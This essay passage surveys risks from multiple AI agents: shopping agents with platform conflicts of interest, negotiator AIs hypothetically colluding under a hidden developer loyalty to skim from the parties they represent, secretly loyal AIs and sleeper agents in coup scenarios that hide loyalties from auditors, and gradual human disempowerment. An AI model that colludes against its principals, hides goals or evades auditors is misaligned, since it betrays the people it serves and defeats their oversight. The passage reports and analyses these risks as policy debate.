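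Other failures arise from the interests of whoever supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues contrast agents that users bring with them to every website with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent may work better on that platform because it has access to more data. But it may steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most, or ignore better offers elsewhere.

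A country without a leading AI company would have a similar problem. It might have to rent its AI negotiator from a company in the country it was negotiating with. It could test the negotiator for bias, but the company would know far more about how the negotiator worked.

### Dots and Muse

The personal agents on sale in late 2026 already raise these questions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse in September, and OpenAI launched its Dots agents later that month. Both connect to a user's other apps and can search, plan and shop. Azhar (2026) warns in *Your agent, whose interests?* that if such "digital butlers" work, they will stand between users and everything they buy.

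Both companies give users some control. According to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), users must approve every purchase, and a separate security agent checks Muse's actions against the permissions the user has given. Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up* describes a similar approval step for Dots, which uses a fingerprint or face scan. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance.

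Requiring a user's approval prevents an agent from spending money without permission, but it has less effect on which products the agent recommends. If an agent compares 200 kettles and shows its user three, the user can reject all three but will not know why the agent left out the other 197.

Those three places could be worth a lot to advertisers. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that OpenAI does not use information from Dots to target ads, but has not ruled out showing ads in Dots. OpenAI said the factors Dots consider include price, availability and reviews, but did not disclose how much weight each gets. Analyst Debra Aho Williamson expects advertisers to start aiming ads at AI agents in 2027, and thinks OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any such ads it sells. Meta says it does not share Muse conversations with its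 advertising systems.

An agent also learns how to influence its user. Business Today's *Meta Muse AI is learning more about you than you may realise* summarises a TIME investigation, which found that Muse updates its profile of each user every hour. The profile can include goals the user never stated, tensions with friends who have never used Muse, and the kinds of prompts that work best on that user. Muse's instructions let agents share lessons about which nudges are persuasive, with identifying details removed. Meta did not dispute the findings and said Muse remembers what users choose to share so that it can help them. This knowledge would also be valuable to anyone who wanted the agent to serve someone other than its user.

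All this is evidence of a conflict of interest, not of agents cheating their users. It is also weak evidence about negotiation, because people use these agents mainly for searching, planning and buying. According to Financial Express, DoorDash and Uber have received relatively few orders from AI agents. Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026) quotes Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's business product team, as saying he never plans to meet with someone else's agent.

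Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal. In his scheme, an agent obeys the law first, then the terms of the company that provides it, and within those limits works only for its user. If switching is easy, users will soon abandon an agent that exploits them. But they have to notice the exploitation first, and in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with a weaker agent did not notice that they were getting worse prices. Platforms can also limit the choice of agents. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while steering customers to its own agent, Alexa.

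### Agents that collude

Two agents might also cooperate against the people they represent. The closest evidence comes from pricing algorithms. Calvano and colleagues (2020), whom Shahidi and colleagues cite, found in simulations that simple learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although each maximised only its own firm's profit and could not communicate with the others. Those programs colluded at the customers' expense but served their own firms well. To collude against their principals, negotiators would need a shared interest, for instance because one developer had built both and given them a hidden loyalty to itself.

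Such collusion could make the blocs lose much of what they gain from peace and still look like success to them. If the two blocs make peace, they save 80 units they would otherwise spend on arms. Suppose their negotiators report that peace requires a joint inspection body with a budget of 60 units, and the developer secretly controls that body. Each bloc keeps 20 units and gets 22 points, twice what it gets from rivalry, so both should accept if they believe no better deal exists. The negotiators could take almost all of the 80 units before either bloc would prefer rivalry.

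Each bloc could protect itself by having systems from unrelated developers look for better deals. This works only if those systems do not share the hidden loyalty and have enough information about the talks to judge the inspection budget.

### Unequal access to strong agents

Loyal agents could still differ greatly in skill. Krier expects the differences to become small, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The falling price of access to Dots gives his view some support. When they launched on 29 September, individual users needed a $100-a-month plan, according to Infobae. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan on 2 December.

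But a call works equally well if the other person has a better phone, whereas a better negotiator on the other side can cost you money. Shahidi and colleagues add that copying software costs almost nothing, which should keep agents cheap, but prices could rise with the stakes if agents perform better with more computing power. Suppose £100,000 of computing gets a party 2% more. A firm negotiating a £10 million contract would gain £200,000 and should pay, while a tenant arguing over a £500 deposit would gain only £10.

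Krier suggests several remedies. Governments or charities could provide a basic agent for everyone, as public defenders provide legal help, or give people vouchers or computing credits to spend on agents. People could make some decisions, such as those about a neighbourhood's character, with equal votes instead of money. Agents could also form coalitions quickly. If 10,000 residents threatened by a factory's pollution each contributed £10, they could afford the same £100,000 of computing as the firm.

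A reader on the Cosmos Institute's blog objected that the problem goes beyond price, because a party with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the contract. AIs might also differ in intelligence much more than people do, so a world of contracts could favour the rich even more than today's does. Krier's essay relies on courts, automatic escrow and AI audits to deal with cheating and corruption. These would help if the auditors were about as capable as the richest party's agent, but the essay doesn't explain how to stop a party whose agent can outwit them all. Public money for agents should therefore go to courts and regulators as well as to poorer users.

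Even identical agents would not get identical deals, because each side's result depends on what it could get without a deal.

### Losing influence gradually

Most people today have something to offer because others need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need has kept economies, cultures and governments roughly aligned with human interests, and that AI could remove that need without a sudden takeover.

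In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money by working and influence production through what they buy. If AI does the work, firms that keep humans in charge will lose to faster rivals, and most people will lose both their wages and their influence as customers.

AI that can replace workers can greatly reduce their bargaining power. Suppose an owner and a worker produce 100 together, while alone the owner could produce 40 and the worker nothing. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the worker gets 30. If AI lets the owner produce 98 alone, the worker gets only 1, and the owner would lose almost nothing in a strike.

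Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its people or let them vote. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities. If AIs create and spread ideas, an ideology could survive however much it harmed humans. These changes would reinforce each other, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer still.

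Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Under relative disempowerment, someone with bounded values might lose little, while someone with linear values could lose nearly everything.

The main objection is that people do not need wages if they own the AIs. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, cheap copying may drive those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax the wages anyway. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would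 lose theirs. With honest superintelligent advisers, they would see the danger and could agree to prevent it. Davidson guesses that if developers solve the technical problem of alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave two examples of owners who did lose their influence. English aristocrats owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. The aristocrats are an imperfect parallel because other people owned the factories, whereas today's AI owners would own the new source of wealth themselves. The kings are a closer parallel, but neither group had advisers as good as those Davidson imagines.

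Davidson's argument is weakest in a crowded multipolar world. Davidson describes one version of gradual disempowerment with about twenty leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs. In it, competition rewards people who give their AIs more freedom, and users come to prefer systems that play down the risks. Thousands of firms and billions of customers would find it much harder to agree to stop this than a few dozen leaders would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence, a doubt that applies to both sides of the debate. A society in which most people had lost their income might not be stable enough for that progress to continue.

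### AI-enabled coups

A small group might also take power deliberately. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI systems that replaced these people could be loyal to one leader. The danger is greatest in the military, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

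The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace most staff with obedient AIs and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until an army bought robots that had it. Researchers have already built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them.

A few people might instead keep the most capable AI to themselves and use millions of copies to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a campaign. They could also use this advantage to hide secret loyalties from less capable auditors. All these routes require AI far beyond what existed when Forethought wrote the report.

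One objection is that a plotter has to trust the AIs. Someone who uses AIs to seize a country gives them the means to keep it for themselves, and can no longer rely on people to restrain them. If the AIs secretly have other goals, the plotter will soon lose power too. Forethought agrees that a coup with such AIs might succeed only temporarily. This risk gives a well-informed plotter a strong reason to hesitate, but it does not protect anyone from a reckless one, and it no longer applies if developers learn to make AIs reliably obedient.

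Military AIs might also refuse illegal orders. Forethought expects the public to push for this, but worries that a tense rivalry with another country would rush the work. In its haste, an army might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first if they conflict. An arms race between powers can therefore make a coup within one of them more likely, which is another reason to negotiate limits early.

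Forethought believes that the right precautions could make the risk very low. Developers would audit models for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. A powerful leader could undo many of these precautions, so governments would have to establish them before anyone had a clear opportunity to seize power.

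### Why a few rulers make poor moral traders

If coups put a dictator in charge of each of three superpowers, the world would still be multipolar, but only three people's values would count. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists this concentration of power as a major obstacle to moral trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view.

If 1% of people hold a view, and chance alone decides who rules, the probability that at least one of n rulers holds it is

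1 − 0.99ⁿ.

A view that no ruler holds has no resources to trade with. Without trade, the number of rulers still makes no difference on average if values are linear, but it makes a large difference if they are bounded. The table uses the earlier curve for bounded values and assumes that rulers have equal shares.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one holds the view | Average value if linear | Average value if bounded |
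|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 53% |

Trade can have a similar effect even for people with linear values, if others will sell them distant galaxies cheaply. But the formula also applies to harmful views. If 1% of people would threaten mass suffering to get their way, there is a 63% chance that a hundred rulers include at least one of them.

People who reach the top of a state or an AI company usually wanted power and were good at getting it, so rulers are not a random sample of the population. Someone who seizes power in a coup is probably unusually ruthless. If a view held by 1% of the population is only a tenth as common among rulers, the chance that at least one of a hundred rulers holds it falls from 63% to below 10%.

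Rulers also tend to resemble each other, because they come from the same schools, parties and companies, and often choose their own colleagues. If a hundred rulers belong to ten circles whose members all think alike, they count as only ten independent draws, and the chance is again about 10%.

Selection can help some views too. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care about the distant future may save more and so gradually become richer. They note, however, that patient people may be selfish or follow a misguided ideology. Saving would also take time to shift wealth, and a coup could settle who rules long before it did.

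### Those who cannot bargain

Animals, most digital minds and people who do not yet exist take no part in any of these negotiations. They cannot offer anything or threaten to walk away, so a deal can be efficient for all the negotiating parties but terrible for those left out. They depend on someone else caring enough to give something up for them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are fairly hopeful about cases where protecting digital minds would reduce output only slightly. Even if most people care little about these minds, a minority that does care could pay the others to treat them better. Suppose these minds work on all 100 units of resources in the two-bloc example, and treating them decently would reduce output by 0.5%. A group with one unit could compensate all the owners using half of it. If decent treatment reduced output by 5%, the group could protect only a fifth of the minds, even if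 it spent everything.

Protection therefore depends on how much it costs, whether anyone with resources cares, and whether that person can check that the owners keep their promise. Payment can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop, as with Ord's moral trades.

Technology could reduce the cost of protecting farmed animals. In the poll discussion, Ariel Simnegar expected AI aligned with humans to care as little about animals as most humans do, but hoped it would speed up the development of meat grown without them. Tristan Katz was wary of such hopes, because many people like eating animals and have not switched to the good alternatives already available. An AI might also engineer more productive animals without regard to their suffering. Tidmarsh replied to Katz that growing a whole animal, with a brain and bones, cannot be the most efficient way to make meat. If Tidmarsh is right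 about efficiency and Katz about taste, someone would still have to compensate people who prefer eating animals, but would not have to pay for the meat itself.

Wild animals are harder to protect in this way. Simnegar worried that if AI shares society's preference for larger wild populations, it might spread wild animals across the galaxy without considering whether their lives are good. People who wanted to prevent that would have to outbid those who love wilderness.

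Digital minds may be able to speak for themselves, which Bova thought could make people sympathise with them more easily than with animals. But if they mostly deal with other AIs, humans may never hear them. If AI systems take control, some digital minds will negotiate, and humans will need a negotiator who cares about them.

Future people cannot yet object to decisions made now, including a decision never to create them. On many moral views, creating more happy lives is good, but only people alive now can give up resources to do it. The present generation could also sign unbreakable contracts that divide up distant galaxies before most of the people who will live there exist.

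Governments could also protect those who cannot bargain by changing the rights that exist before bargaining starts. If the law gave digital minds an unsellable right to decent treatment, the owners would bear the loss and the group that cares about digital minds could keep its unit. Rival powers would have to adopt the same law, because any power without it would get half a percent more from its resources.
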